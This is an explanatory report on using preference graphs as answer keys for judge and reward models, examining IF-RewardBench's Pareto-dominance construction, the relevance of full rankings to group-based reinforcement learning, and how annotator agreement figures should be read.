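# Preference graphs as ground truth for ranking several model responses

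## What a preference graph is and why several responses are compared

A preference graph records which responses to an instruction are better than which others. Each node is one response from a language model, and each edge is an arrow between two responses. In this report, arrows run from the better response to the worse. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) draw them the other way in *IF-RewardBench*, the leading benchmark built on such graphs. Researchers use the graphs as an answer key, or ground truth. They give the same responses to a model that grades text and measure how well its ranking agrees with the arrows.

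A model that grades text is a judge model. Some judge models are ordinary language models with a prompt asking them to score or compare responses. Others are reward models, which developers train on preference data to output a number for an instruction and a response together. The usual training data, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe it, consist of pairs with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. Training adjusts the scores r so that they predict those choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

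P(A is better than B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% for a response that leads by one point. Developers use the scores to filter data, to pick the best of several responses before a user sees any of them, and above all as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns to produce responses that score well.

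The real test of a reward model is therefore the language model trained with it, but this test requires a full training run for each reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained copies of one small model with nine different reward models. They put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes. They then looked for measurements that would have predicted the results without a training run. The best was plain accuracy on labelled pairs, which is how often the reward model preferred the same answer as the human voter. Nine runs from a single base model are a small sample, but nearly every benchmark for judge models follows the same reasoning and uses labelled preferences in place of a training run. Errors in the labels therefore lead to errors in the evaluation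 of the judge.

### One pair, one winner or the whole order

Suppose the true ranking of four responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. A benchmark can record all of this ranking or only part of it.

| Label | Edges recorded | Rankings of the four still possible | Chance of passing by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair | A→B | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | A→B, A→C, A→D | 6 of 24 | 25% |
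| Full ranking | A→B, A→C, A→D, B→C, B→D, C→D | 1 of 24 | about 4% |

Most older benchmarks use single pairs. Malik and colleagues moved to one correct response and three wrong ones, partly because a judge that guesses then scores only 25% and strong judges have more room to show a difference. Best-of-N is also a stricter test of whether a judge can identify the best response because, as *RMGAP* (2026) points out, the judge fails the item if it ranks even one rival above the preferred response. But a best-of-4 label doesn't rank the three rejected responses against each other, so a judge can get all three of those comparisons wrong and still score full marks.

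A label that names only the winner settles a smaller share of the pairs as the number of responses grows. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m responses, so four responses make 6 pairs, eight make 28 and nineteen make 171. The label settles only the m − 1 pairs that include the winner, which is half of all pairs for four responses, a quarter for eight and roughly a tenth for nineteen. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences over the outputs of 8 models for questions about images and 19 models for questions about videos.

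Full rankings take more work to collect, and a partial ranking is one compromise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends having annotators rank only the top three of eight responses, which it says causes "minimal quality loss." This shows which response is preferred in 18 of the 28 pairs.

The number of edges can overstate how much evidence a dataset contains, though. Someone who ranks A, B, C and D makes at least three decisions between neighbours, and the other three edges follow from those. With eight responses, seven neighbouring pairs determine all 28 edges. If the annotator misplaces one response by several ranks, several edges are wrong together, so 28 edges from one ranking provide much less evidence than 28 separate judgments would.

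### Why the order below first place matters

Whether the order of the lower-ranked responses matters depends on what the judge is used for. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N responses, keeps the one with the highest score and discards the rest, so their order doesn't matter. A best-of-N label fits this use well, and results from Malik and colleagues support this. When they had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses, the quality of the choices correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark scores.

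By contrast, group-based reinforcement learning, which *RankBuffer* (2026) calls a widely adopted paradigm, compares several responses to the same instruction. The original method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each instruction, the model in training writes a group of responses, and a reward model or other scorer gives each a reward. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one.

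Suppose the judge gives A, B, C and D the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1. The average is 2.5, so before the division the advantages are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the judge swaps the rewards for B and C, A still comes first and the judge still passes a best-of-4 test. But B now gets −0.5 and C gets +0.5, so training discourages the better of the two and encourages the worse. Swapping C and D does less damage because both advantages stay negative, but training then discourages D, the worst response, less than it should.

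There is a neat way to see that every pair takes part. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, write the advantage, in the variant that leaves out the division, as a sum of comparisons:

advantage of response i = (1/G) × Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ) = rᵢ − average reward

Here G is the size of the group and the sum runs over all the other responses j. For B in the example, the differences are −1 against A, +1 against C and +2 against D. They add up to 2, and dividing by the group size of 4 gives +0.5. All six pairs enter the training signal, including the three that a best-of-4 label leaves out. *RankBuffer* makes the dependence on order explicit by putting eight responses in a complete order and assigning evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the last to +1 for the first, so moving up one place always raises the reward by the same amount.

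Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, tested how much harm such mistakes do by training a small model on school mathematics in groups of eight responses and flipping the sign of a random share of the advantages. Final accuracy fell as more signs were flipped, and flipping 5% lowered it by about 4%. This figure doesn't apply directly to judge errors, because random flips affect the best and worst responses as often as the middling ones. A derivation in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that a noisy judge mostly flips responses near the group's average. Those responses have small advantages, so each flip probably does less harm. A best-of-N test also doesn't measure how these responses are ordered among themselves.

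Wen and colleagues make the same complaint when they call pair and best-of-N tests "winner-take-all". Judges that are about equally good at picking the best response can differ in how well they rank all of them. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave judge models sets of four long research reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the best report in 81% of the sets and Qwen3-235B-Instruct in 79%, but Gemini got the full order exactly right in 31% and Qwen in 61%. Full-order scores are lower partly because a single swap makes the order wrong, and with only 33 sets, the gap between the two models is about ten sets. Still, someone choosing between these judges by their best-of-4 scores would have missed that gap.

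None of these experiments directly tests whether better ranking improves training, which would require training language models with judges that are equally good at finding the winner but unequal at ranking the rest. Benchmark scores are also only loosely linked to training results. Malik and colleagues ran 17 reward models through PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that doesn't compare responses within a group, and found that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. The model each reward model was built on mattered more. Results dropped sharply when it came from a different fine-tuned line (Llama Instruct, for example) than the model in training (Tulu), even if the reward model's benchmark score was high. A ranking score alone therefore shouldn't be expected to predict the result of a training run. The case for ranking labels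 rests on a solid argument from how group-based training computes its signal, and on Kim's flipped signs.

### Tournaments, partial orders and cycles

If every pair among A, B, C and D has exactly one edge, the graph is called a tournament, after round-robin sporting events without draws. The full ranking above is a tournament with six edges. It is also transitive, meaning that whenever one response beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. For example, A→B and B→C imply A→C.

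Separate judgments don't have to form a consistent ranking. A judge that compares two responses at a time may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the three responses can't be ranked, because whichever is placed first has lost to one of the others. If a fourth response, D, loses to all three, the graph shows that D is last but not which response is first.

Cycles are easy to produce by accident. Four responses form six pairs, and each pair can point in either direction, so there are 64 possible tournaments. Only 24 of them are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, so a judge that chose at random for every pair would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time. Real judge models do so far less often, and *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of graphs with a cycle to measure a judge's instability. This share measures only random error.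 A judge that consistently preferred longer answers would rank the four responses by length without a cycle, and could be wrong about every pair.

Many graphs without cycles also fall short of a full ranking. Suppose an instruction has two requirements, one for length and one for tone. A meets both, B meets only the length requirement, C meets only the tone requirement, and D meets neither. Then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D, which makes five edges. B and C have no edge between them because each meets a requirement the other doesn't. The graph is a partial order: it is transitive and has no cycles, but it leaves some pairs unranked. Two rankings fit it, one with B ahead of C and one with C ahead of B, and a fair test should accept either. Wen and colleagues build graphs of this type. A best-of-4 label is also a partial order, but it has only three edges, from the best response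 to each of the others.

### Pairs without an edge

An absent edge between B and C can mean different things, and the picture of the graph looks the same in each case.

The pair may be undecided, as in the example just given, which means that someone has examined both responses but the standard in use doesn't settle which is better. It may be a tie, which is a stronger finding because it means B and C are equally good. Or the comparison may be missing because nobody made it.

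Missing comparisons, ties and undecided pairs allow different inferences. If A→B and B→C are recorded but nobody compared A with C, we can infer A→C by transitivity. If B ties with C, and C with D, then B and D should tie as well. The same inference fails for undecided pairs. Suppose B meets the requirements on length and language, C meets only the one on tone, and D meets only the one on length. B against C and C against D are both undecided, but B is clearly better than D, so treating "undecided" as "equal" would erase a real preference.

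Benchmarks differ in how they handle pairs without a strict preference. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes 3,600 comparisons made by a fixed rule. It keeps the 1,220 that gave a strict preference and discards the rest, about two thirds, as ties. Frick and colleagues also dropped the votes in which people chose "tie" before computing accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), a tie is a separate label, and a judge gets credit on a tied pair only if it also declares a tie. Malik and colleagues test ties on purpose with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

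Missing comparisons can make a full ranking impossible. If people compare only A with B and C with D, no chain of edges connects the two pairs, so no method can rank C relative to A. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which ranks whole models by their pairwise results, includes a check that the observed comparisons connect all the models before ranking them.

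### What to ask of a preference graph

How much a ranking deserves trust depends mostly on who or what sets each edge, what prevents or repairs contradictions, and who checks the result.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* uses judge models to score each report against a detailed list of criteria, and these scores set the graph's edges. The edges can't contradict each other, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. This consistency is useful, but it holds even when the scores are wrong, so wrong scores have to be caught by checking. Liu and colleagues had annotators with doctorates, or working towards one, remove the sets on which their own assessment "diverged completely" from the judge models'. A ranking of four reports with two neighbours swapped doesn't diverge completely from the right one, so it could well have passed this check.

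## IF-RewardBench: turning constraint checks into a graph

The edges in IF-RewardBench, a benchmark about instruction following, also come from a rule, but this rule uses yes/no checks. People make those checks for about three quarters of the instructions. An instruction usually contains several constraints, such as a word limit, a format or a tone, and a response can meet some and miss others. Wen and colleagues first posted the benchmark in March 2026 and presented it in July at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

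Besides criticizing winner-take-all tests, IF-RewardBench objects that earlier benchmarks mostly use single requests with constraints that a short program can check, and that many take their labels from scripts or judge models without human checking. The second objection is too sweeping for RewardBench 2. A script decides there which responses meet the constraint, but Malik and colleagues also read every item to make sure that meeting the constraint hadn't spoiled the answer. The two benchmarks differ more clearly in size. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 has 160 instructions and 480 preferences, while IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions, 6,011 responses and 9,145 edges.

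### From 24,600 instructions to 842 graphs

Wen and colleagues started with about 24,600 instructions. Some came from 14 public benchmarks, some came from real applications, and others were made by having a language model, DeepSeek-R1, add constraints to simple requests from users of a chat service. They filtered the instructions by length, had language models score the rest for quality and complexity, and kept those with high scores. They then grouped similar instructions and picked a representative subset. Finally, people removed instructions that were ambiguous or contradictory, that asked for something a language model can't do (such as making an image), or that needed highly specialised knowledge. This left 3,978 instructions.

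A language model then drafted a checklist of constraints for each instruction, unless the source benchmark already supplied one, and people corrected the checklists. For example, one instruction asks for a sentence and a list of the different letters it uses. Its checklist has four items: the sentence is meaningful, it has at least eight words, it uses at most ten different letters, and the response lists those letters. Wen and colleagues used the checklists to balance the collection by number and type of constraint, which cut it to 2,459 instructions.

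The finished benchmark has only 842, and the paper gives no reason for the last cut. One likely cause is that many instructions produced no usable preferences. If all eight responses to an instruction meet the same constraints, none is better than another and there is no graph to build. This should happen more often with strong models, because their responses more often meet every constraint. The final counts fit this explanation, since GPT-5 wrote the responses for 20 graphs and MiniCPM4.1-8B, a small open model, wrote them for 89. But the counts would look the same if GPT-5 had received fewer instructions to begin with.

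IF-RewardBench draws more on weaker models than on stronger ones. Four small open models wrote the responses for 327 graphs, and four proprietary models, including GPT-5, wrote those for 107. A judge's score therefore depends more on how well it ranks responses from small models than responses from the best ones.

The 842 instructions average 5.38 constraints each. Of these, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 include a system prompt, a set of standing rules that takes priority over what the user asks. Public benchmarks supplied 538 of the instructions, real applications 204, and DeepSeek-R1 the other 100. Three of the public benchmarks come with scripts that check each constraint, and Wen and colleagues used them for the 218 instructions from those benchmarks. Human annotators checked the responses to the rest.

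### Eight responses from one model

Sixteen models wrote responses, but all eight responses to any one instruction come from the same model. Wen and colleagues took this design from Malik and colleagues, who explain that a response has to answer the request well and also meet the constraint, and it isn't clear in advance whether a poor answer that meets the constraint is better than a good answer that misses it. Responses from one model tend to be of similar quality, so comparing them depends mainly on whether they meet the constraint. Malik and colleagues also dropped the constraints that most harmed the answers, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

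Using one model per graph also limits favouritism. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. This bias gives a judge no advantage when the same model wrote every response. Using one model also suits group-based reinforcement learning, where all the responses in a group come from the model being trained. But IF-RewardBench can't measure how well a judge compares responses from different models, which someone choosing between two models needs to know.

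Length doesn't predict which response is better either. The better response is longer on 49.35% of the edges, so a judge that always preferred the longer response would do about as well as chance.

### Averages and Pareto dominance

The simplest way to rank responses from their checks is to count how many constraints each one meets. If a checklist has n constraints, and jₖ is 1 when the response meets constraint k and 0 when it doesn't, the average score is:

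r = (1/n) × Σ jₖ

Wen and colleagues use this formula to turn a judge model's checks into a score, but not to build the answer key. The sentence task shows why. One response is "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat" with a correct list of its letters. It has eight words but uses 13 different letters. Another is "She sees bees at the tree", which uses only seven letters but has six words and no list. The cat sentence meets three constraints and the bee sentence two, so the average puts the cat sentence first. But the limit on letters is the hard part of the task, and a user who cared most about it could reasonably prefer the bee sentence.

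To avoid such disputes, Wen and colleagues add an edge only when one response Pareto dominates the other. Write aₖ and bₖ for the checks on responses A and B. Then A→B if and only if

aₖ ≥ bₖ for every constraint k, and aₖ > bₖ for at least one constraint k.

In words, A meets every constraint that B meets and at least one more. The cat and bee sentences get no edge, because each meets a constraint that the other misses. A third response, "I see three green trees in the street", has eight words, eight different letters and a correct list, so it dominates both.

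Four responses to an instruction with three constraints show how the two methods differ:

| Response | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 | Constraint 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The averages give five strict preferences and one tie: A beats the other three, B and D both beat C, and B ties with D. Pareto dominance gives only four edges, A→B, A→C, A→D and B→C. It leaves B and D undecided because each meets a constraint that the other fails, constraint 2 for B and constraint 3 for D. It also leaves C and D undecided, even though D meets twice as many constraints, because C meets constraint 2 and D doesn't.

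If A dominates B under the Pareto rule, A also has the higher average, because it meets every constraint B meets and at least one more. The same is true of any weighted average in which every weight is positive. When each response meets a constraint that the other misses, the order depends on the weights. With equal weights, D beats C by 0.67 to 0.33. If constraint 2 has 60% of the weight and the others have 20% each, C wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The Pareto edges are therefore exactly the preferences that hold for any positive weights.

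### Why the graph has no cycles

Pareto dominance is transitive. Suppose A dominates B and B dominates C. Then aₖ ≥ bₖ ≥ cₖ for every constraint k. For at least one constraint, aₖ > bₖ ≥ cₖ, so aₖ > cₖ. Therefore A dominates C.

The graph can't contain a cycle either. Every edge runs from a response that meets more constraints to one that meets fewer, so the number of constraints met falls at each step and no path can return to its starting point.

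As with the scores in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, this consistency comes from the rule and isn't evidence that the annotators judged well. The graph would be transitive and free of cycles even if they had answered every check at random.

Mistakes in the checks produce wrong or missing edges. Suppose an annotator wrongly decides that B meets constraint 3. B's checks then match A's, so A→B disappears. B also appears to dominate D, which adds the false edge B→D. One wrong check has changed two of the six pairs, and the graph still looks orderly. The annotators later review the edges and remove doubtful ones. Removing edges can't create a cycle, but it can break transitivity if they remove A→C and keep A→B and B→C.

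### How many pairs get an edge

Wen and colleagues examine every pair of responses, but their graphs rank only some of them. The 842 graphs have 9,145 edges, an average of 10.86 per graph, or about 39% of the 28 pairs among eight responses. A reader could easily misread their description of each graph as "containing all pairwise preferences among multiple responses" to mean that it ranks every pair.

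The graphs look fuller than this because Wen and colleagues drop any response without an edge. The average graph keeps 7.14 responses, or about 22 pairs, and roughly half of those pairs have an edge. But a judge used in training would have to score all eight responses, so 39% is the more useful figure.

Most of the gaps exist because the rule left pairs unordered, not because annotators later removed edges. The annotators kept 71.2% of the rule's edges. Even if all the edges they removed had belonged to the 842 final graphs, the rule would have ordered only about 15 of the 28 pairs in each graph.

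Long checklists make the problem worse. Annotators and scripts found that the responses met 74.6% of the constraints. Suppose that each response meets each constraint with this probability, independently of everything else. The chance that a pair gets an edge then depends only on the length of the checklist:

| Constraints | Pairs with an edge | Pairs with identical checks | Pairs where each response meets something the other misses |
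|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| 5 | 51% | 9% | 39% |
| 10 | 23% | 1% | 76% |

Real checks aren't independent, because eight responses from one model tend to fail the same hard constraints. The real graphs therefore probably have more pairs with identical checks and fewer conflicts than the table suggests. Still, each added constraint makes it more likely that two responses each pass a check the other fails, so complex instructions should tend to leave more trade-offs undecided.

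Because those pairs are undecided, the graph can't measure how a judge handles trade-offs. In the example with four responses, one judge might put C just above D and another might put D far above C, and no edge would show either to be wrong. But a judge's untested opinion of C and D still affects group-based training. Responses with identical checks are tied on the checklist, so a judge that separates them must be using something other than the yes/no checks. The dataset stores the checks as well as the edges, so researchers can study ties and trade-offs separately.

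### When some constraints matter more

The average score gives each constraint the same weight. The Pareto rule uses no weights, but it also treats constraints equally, because any of them can block an edge, however trivial it is. If one response is in the wrong language and the other's only fault is that its title isn't in bold, the rule can't rank them, although most users could.

*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese instructions, divides each checklist into primary and secondary requirements to record which constraints matter most. On average, 1.84 of an instruction's 4.24 constraints are primary. A response fails if it misses any primary requirement. Otherwise it scores 0.5 plus half the share of secondary requirements it meets, and it passes if that score is above 0.8.

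Suppose constraint 2 in the example is primary and the other two are secondary. A then scores 1, B scores 0.75, C scores 0.5 and D fails outright. This ranks all four responses and so decides both undecided pairs. D comes last, although it ties for second on the plain average.

Priorities can also change how whole models rank. On CFBench, GPT-4-Turbo met slightly more constraints than ERNIE-4-Turbo (85.3% against 85.1%) and met every constraint on more instructions (58.1% against 56.1%), but ERNIE had the higher priority score (69.0% against 67.2%). These gaps are small, so priorities probably matter most when two models or responses are already close. IF-RewardBench takes 25 of its instructions from CFBench, but its rule doesn't use priorities.

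*SPA* (2025), a method for making training data, ranks responses by their score on a main objective and uses a second objective only to break ties. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) has a language model give each checklist item a weight from 0 to 100. Applied to IF-RewardBench, a strict order of constraints or a set of weights would decide many of the pairs that the Pareto rule leaves open. Neither could produce a cycle, because both sort the responses. But a person or model has to decide how much each constraint matters, and a mistake there would put wrong edges into the answer key. For an answer key, the smaller set of edges that hold under any weights seems safer, as long as nobody mistakes it for a full ranking.

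The way a checklist divides up an instruction also affects the result. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark of constraint checks, gives the example of an instruction that asks for a game's age rating and an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The response gives only the rating. Annotators marked three of the five constraints as violated, because the missing explanation also fails on length and tone. This one omission lowers the response's average score by three fifths. Wen and colleagues tell the model that drafts their checklists to merge constraints that depend on each other, which should make such triple counting less common.

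### When a response nearly meets a constraint

IF-RewardBench's yes/no checks also don't record how badly a response fails. Under the annotators' guidelines, any omission or error counts as a failure to follow the constraint. Suppose an instruction sets a limit of 500 words and asks for a title. A response of 510 words and one of 2,000 words both fail on length. If both have a title, their checks are identical and the graph has no edge between them, although the shorter one is closer to what the user wanted. If only the 2,000-word response has a title, the rule ranks it above the 510-word one.

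To address this, Wen and colleagues ask their annotators to remove edges where the losing response breaks a shared constraint less severely. This helps in the case with one title but not in the case with two, where the problem is a missing edge. They also concede that yes/no answers may suit some constraints poorly, especially those on style or role-playing.

MCJudgeBench adds a middle label, "partial". Its 141 instructions come from InFoBench and ComplexBench, two of the benchmarks that IF-RewardBench also draws on. Lee and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write one response to each, because stronger models meet almost every constraint. People then labelled 653 constraints, 555 as "yes", 65 as "no" and 33 as "partial". So about a third of the constraints that weren't fully met were partly met, and a strict yes/no scheme would count these as failures.

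It is less certain that people can apply the middle label reliably. Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). But that sample should contain only about three "partial" labels, so the kappa is weak evidence of agreement on those. Lee and colleagues note that borderline cases remain hard to label.

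Most of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested called partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial". This is hard to see from overall accuracy, because a judge that always answered "yes" would be right on 85.0% of the constraints. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 85.8%, and GPT-5.2 was right on only 80.9%, even with reasoning switched on.

The judges look better on macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and counts both missed cases and false alarms. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.31, while the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.64. So the judges do find real failures, but many also report failures where the annotators saw none.

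MCJudgeBench has only one original response per instruction, so it has no preference graphs, but the Pareto rule would work with its labels if "partial" counted as one half. The proofs above use only "greater than" and "at least", so they also hold for three levels. In the word-limit example, the 510-word response could get one half for length and the 2,000-word response 0. If both have a title, the shorter one is preferred. If only the longer one has a title, each response is ahead on one constraint, so the pair becomes undecided without anyone removing an edge by hand.

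If model judges supplied the labels instead of people, a finer scale would give them more room to be inconsistent. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same items, with the randomness in its answers left on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning changed its label at least once on 5.2% of the constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, did so on 35.4%. A Pareto graph built from any one of these runs would have no cycles, even where the next run would have produced different edges.

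## IF-RewardBench: what the human annotators do

The Pareto rule turns any set of checks into an orderly graph, so IF-RewardBench relies mainly on people to prevent wrong edges. Of the 22 annotators Wen and colleagues recruited, eleven had studied computer science, six literature, and five economics, mathematics, chemistry or civil engineering. All had to complete a tutorial and pass an exam, though Wen and colleagues don't describe the exam or give its pass mark. Five professional data engineers and the authors spot-checked the annotators' work.

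The annotators corrected the checklists, then judged the responses against them, and finally reviewed the edges that the rule had produced.

### Correcting the checklists

Annotators received the full text of each instruction, including any system prompt and earlier conversation, along with a draft checklist. Under the guidelines, they checked the draft for five kinds of error: vague items (such as "your response must be correct"), missing constraints, invented constraints, misstated constraints, and constraints from earlier in the conversation that no longer applied. They rewrote any checklist with an error so that each item covered one requirement and made sense on its own.

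This step can determine which way an edge points. In one of the paper's examples, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, but the user then asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The system prompt has priority, so the checklist contains only its requirements, and a response with one sentence in double quotation marks is preferred. If the checklist had contained the user's requirements instead, the edge would have pointed the other way.

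A missing constraint is harder to spot in the finished graph. Suppose again that A meets all three constraints, B misses only the third and D misses only the second. Then A→B is an edge, and neither B nor D dominates the other. If the checklist leaves out the third constraint, A and B look identical and the edge between them disappears, while B appears to dominate D. The annotators who judge the responses can't correct this, because their guidelines tell them to ignore any requirement that isn't on the checklist. Wen and colleagues report no agreement figure for the checklists, and the double checking they describe covers only the judgments and edges.

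### Judging each response

Annotators marked each constraint on the checklist "followed" or "not followed" and wrote a short reason for each choice. Their guidelines were to be strict and to read each constraint in the context of the whole instruction.

It isn't clear how strictly the annotators applied target lengths. If an instruction asks for 500 words, Wen and colleagues' prompt for judge models allows 450 to 550. The printed guidelines for people mention no such tolerance, although the annotators' worked examples may have covered it. If the examples didn't, a strict annotator would fail a 460-word response that a judge model following its prompt would pass.

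Two annotators judged each response independently. An inspector then reviewed every case where they disagreed and a random sample of about a third of the rest. The inspector judged any discrepancy again and discussed it until there was a consensus. This procedure is good at catching one person's mistake but weaker when both annotators make the same one, because the inspector never sees about two thirds of the cases where they agree.

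All eight responses in a graph should also be judged by the same standard, but Wen and colleagues don't say whether the same two people judged all eight. If a lenient pair judged the tone of A and a strict pair judged the tone of B, A could win an edge over B just because its annotators were more lenient. Annotators can differ widely. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that can trigger cognitive biases, two annotators read the same 50 articles, and one marked negativity bias in 24 of them and the other in 11.

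### What a kappa of 0.67 means

In the first round, the two annotators gave the same answer 92% of the time. Responses follow most constraints, though, so two people who never read the text and usually answered "followed" would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, gives the formula as:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

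Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator answered at random but used "followed" and "not followed" as often as they actually did.

Wen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for the first round. They don't report the chance agreement, but it follows from the other two numbers:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.92 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.76

Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on about 76 judgments in 100. The annotators agreed on 92, which is 16 more than expected by chance, or about two thirds of the maximum possible improvement of 24.

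Chance agreement of 0.76 is what we would see if both annotators marked about 86% of constraints as followed, since 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. For 100 judgments, the results would look like this:

| | Second annotator: followed | Second annotator: not followed |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: followed | 82 | 4 |
| First annotator: not followed | 4 | 10 |

At least one annotator saw a failure in 18 cases, but both saw it in only 10 of them. This disagreement is more worrying for a preference graph than it looks from the 92% agreement rate, because every edge depends on a failure by the worse response.

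Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, explain how to measure agreement on each answer separately. For failures, we double the number that both annotators found and divide by the sum of the two annotators' totals. In the table this is 20 / (14 + 14), or 0.71. The same calculation for "followed" gives 0.95.

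Kappa also depends heavily on how common each answer is. Kowalska and colleagues give the example of two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the dogs were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers kept the 53 agreements but split them evenly between passes and failures, kappa rose to 0.77.

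This makes verbal labels for kappa values hard to rely on. Wen and colleagues call their kappa of 0.67 "substantial", a label from a common scale whose thresholds, James notes, are not universally accepted. James also recommends reporting confidence intervals, which Wen and colleagues don't give.

### Reviewing the edges

Once the rule had produced its edges, annotators reviewed them one at a time. They saw the instruction, the checklist and both responses, along with the earlier judgments and the reasons for them. They corrected any wrong judgment and removed the edge if the preference was ambiguous. Two annotators reviewed each edge independently, and the edge stayed only if both approved.

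This review is worthwhile because small error rates add up. With 5.38 constraints per instruction on average, comparing two responses takes about eleven judgments. If 2% of judgments were wrong at random, about a fifth of response pairs would include at least one wrong judgment. Many of these errors would leave the edge between the two responses unchanged, but some would add, remove or reverse it.

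Annotators removed edges mainly for two reasons. The first was that the losing response had less severely violated a constraint that both responses broke. The second was that, in ways unrelated to the instruction, the two responses differed a lot in style, format or writing quality, or the losing response was better in these respects.

It is hard to tell how large a difference had to be, because the appendix prints the guidelines for correcting checklists and judging responses but only summarises those for reviewing edges. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless answer "yes" in the *Responsible NLP Checklist*, a form that accompanies the paper, when asked whether they reported the full instructions to annotators.

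If the two reviewers decided independently and were equally strict, each must have approved about 84% of the edges, since 71.2% survived and 0.84² ≈ 0.71. The true rates could be quite different, because Wen and colleagues don't say how often both reviewers rejected an edge and how often only one did. They also report no kappa for the edges, although the edges are the ground truth for ranking.

Removing edges because of writing quality makes the answer key harder to dispute, but it probably also makes the test easier. Suppose response A follows the instruction but reads badly, and response B reads well but misses a constraint. A judge that gives too much weight to good writing will rank B higher, so including this pair would expose that weakness.

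Judges can't generally identify the better response by its length. The better responses average 1,276 characters and the worse ones 1,248. Length could still help on particular constraints, because a minimum length favours long responses and a word limit favours short ones. These two effects could cancel out in the average.

The review can also miss a true edge hidden by a wrong judgment, because annotators saw only pairs that already had an edge. Two people had the chance to catch a false edge, but nobody reviewed a pair whose edge was missing. Someone might still correct the wrong judgment while reviewing another pair with the same response, but Wen and colleagues don't say whether they then applied the Pareto rule again.

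### What a kappa of 0.87 means

Wen and colleagues report agreement of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.87 for this cross-validation stage, which they call "almost perfect". Their limitations section describes these figures as agreement between annotators, but according to the appendix, the figures measure agreement between the annotators and the final judgments. That is much easier to achieve, because the annotators could see the earlier judgments and any corrections they made became part of the final ones.

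*BAIT* avoids this problem by measuring agreement before the annotators settle their differences, so that the figures reflect how difficult the task is.

People who check existing labels also tend to drift towards them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured it with trained students who labelled the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student corrected labels another student had written from scratch, and two others corrected the output of two parsers, which are programs that analyse grammar. One of the parsers, Turbo, scored 82.3% against the corrected human labels but 89.2% against the corrected version of its own output. A fifth student, who didn't know where the labels came from, compared the versions wherever they differed. These judges preferred the human-based labels to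 the Turbo-based ones more than 60% of the time, so the students correcting Turbo's output had probably missed some of its errors.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) is more reassuring. One group of students who saw suggested labels accepted 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second, and another group accepted 68% and then 69%. The study concludes that the students remained critical, but a steady acceptance rate shows only that their trust didn't grow. Anchoring that was present from the start would produce the same pattern. Berzak and colleagues have stronger evidence because they compared the corrected labels with a version that no parser had influenced.

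Anchoring probably doesn't explain all of the agreement in IF-RewardBench. Most of the earlier judgments came from people, and an inspector had already resolved the disagreements, so reviewers had good reason to accept most of those judgments. However, *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers can be anchored too. The figure of 0.87 doesn't distinguish correct judgments from ones that reviewers accepted too easily.

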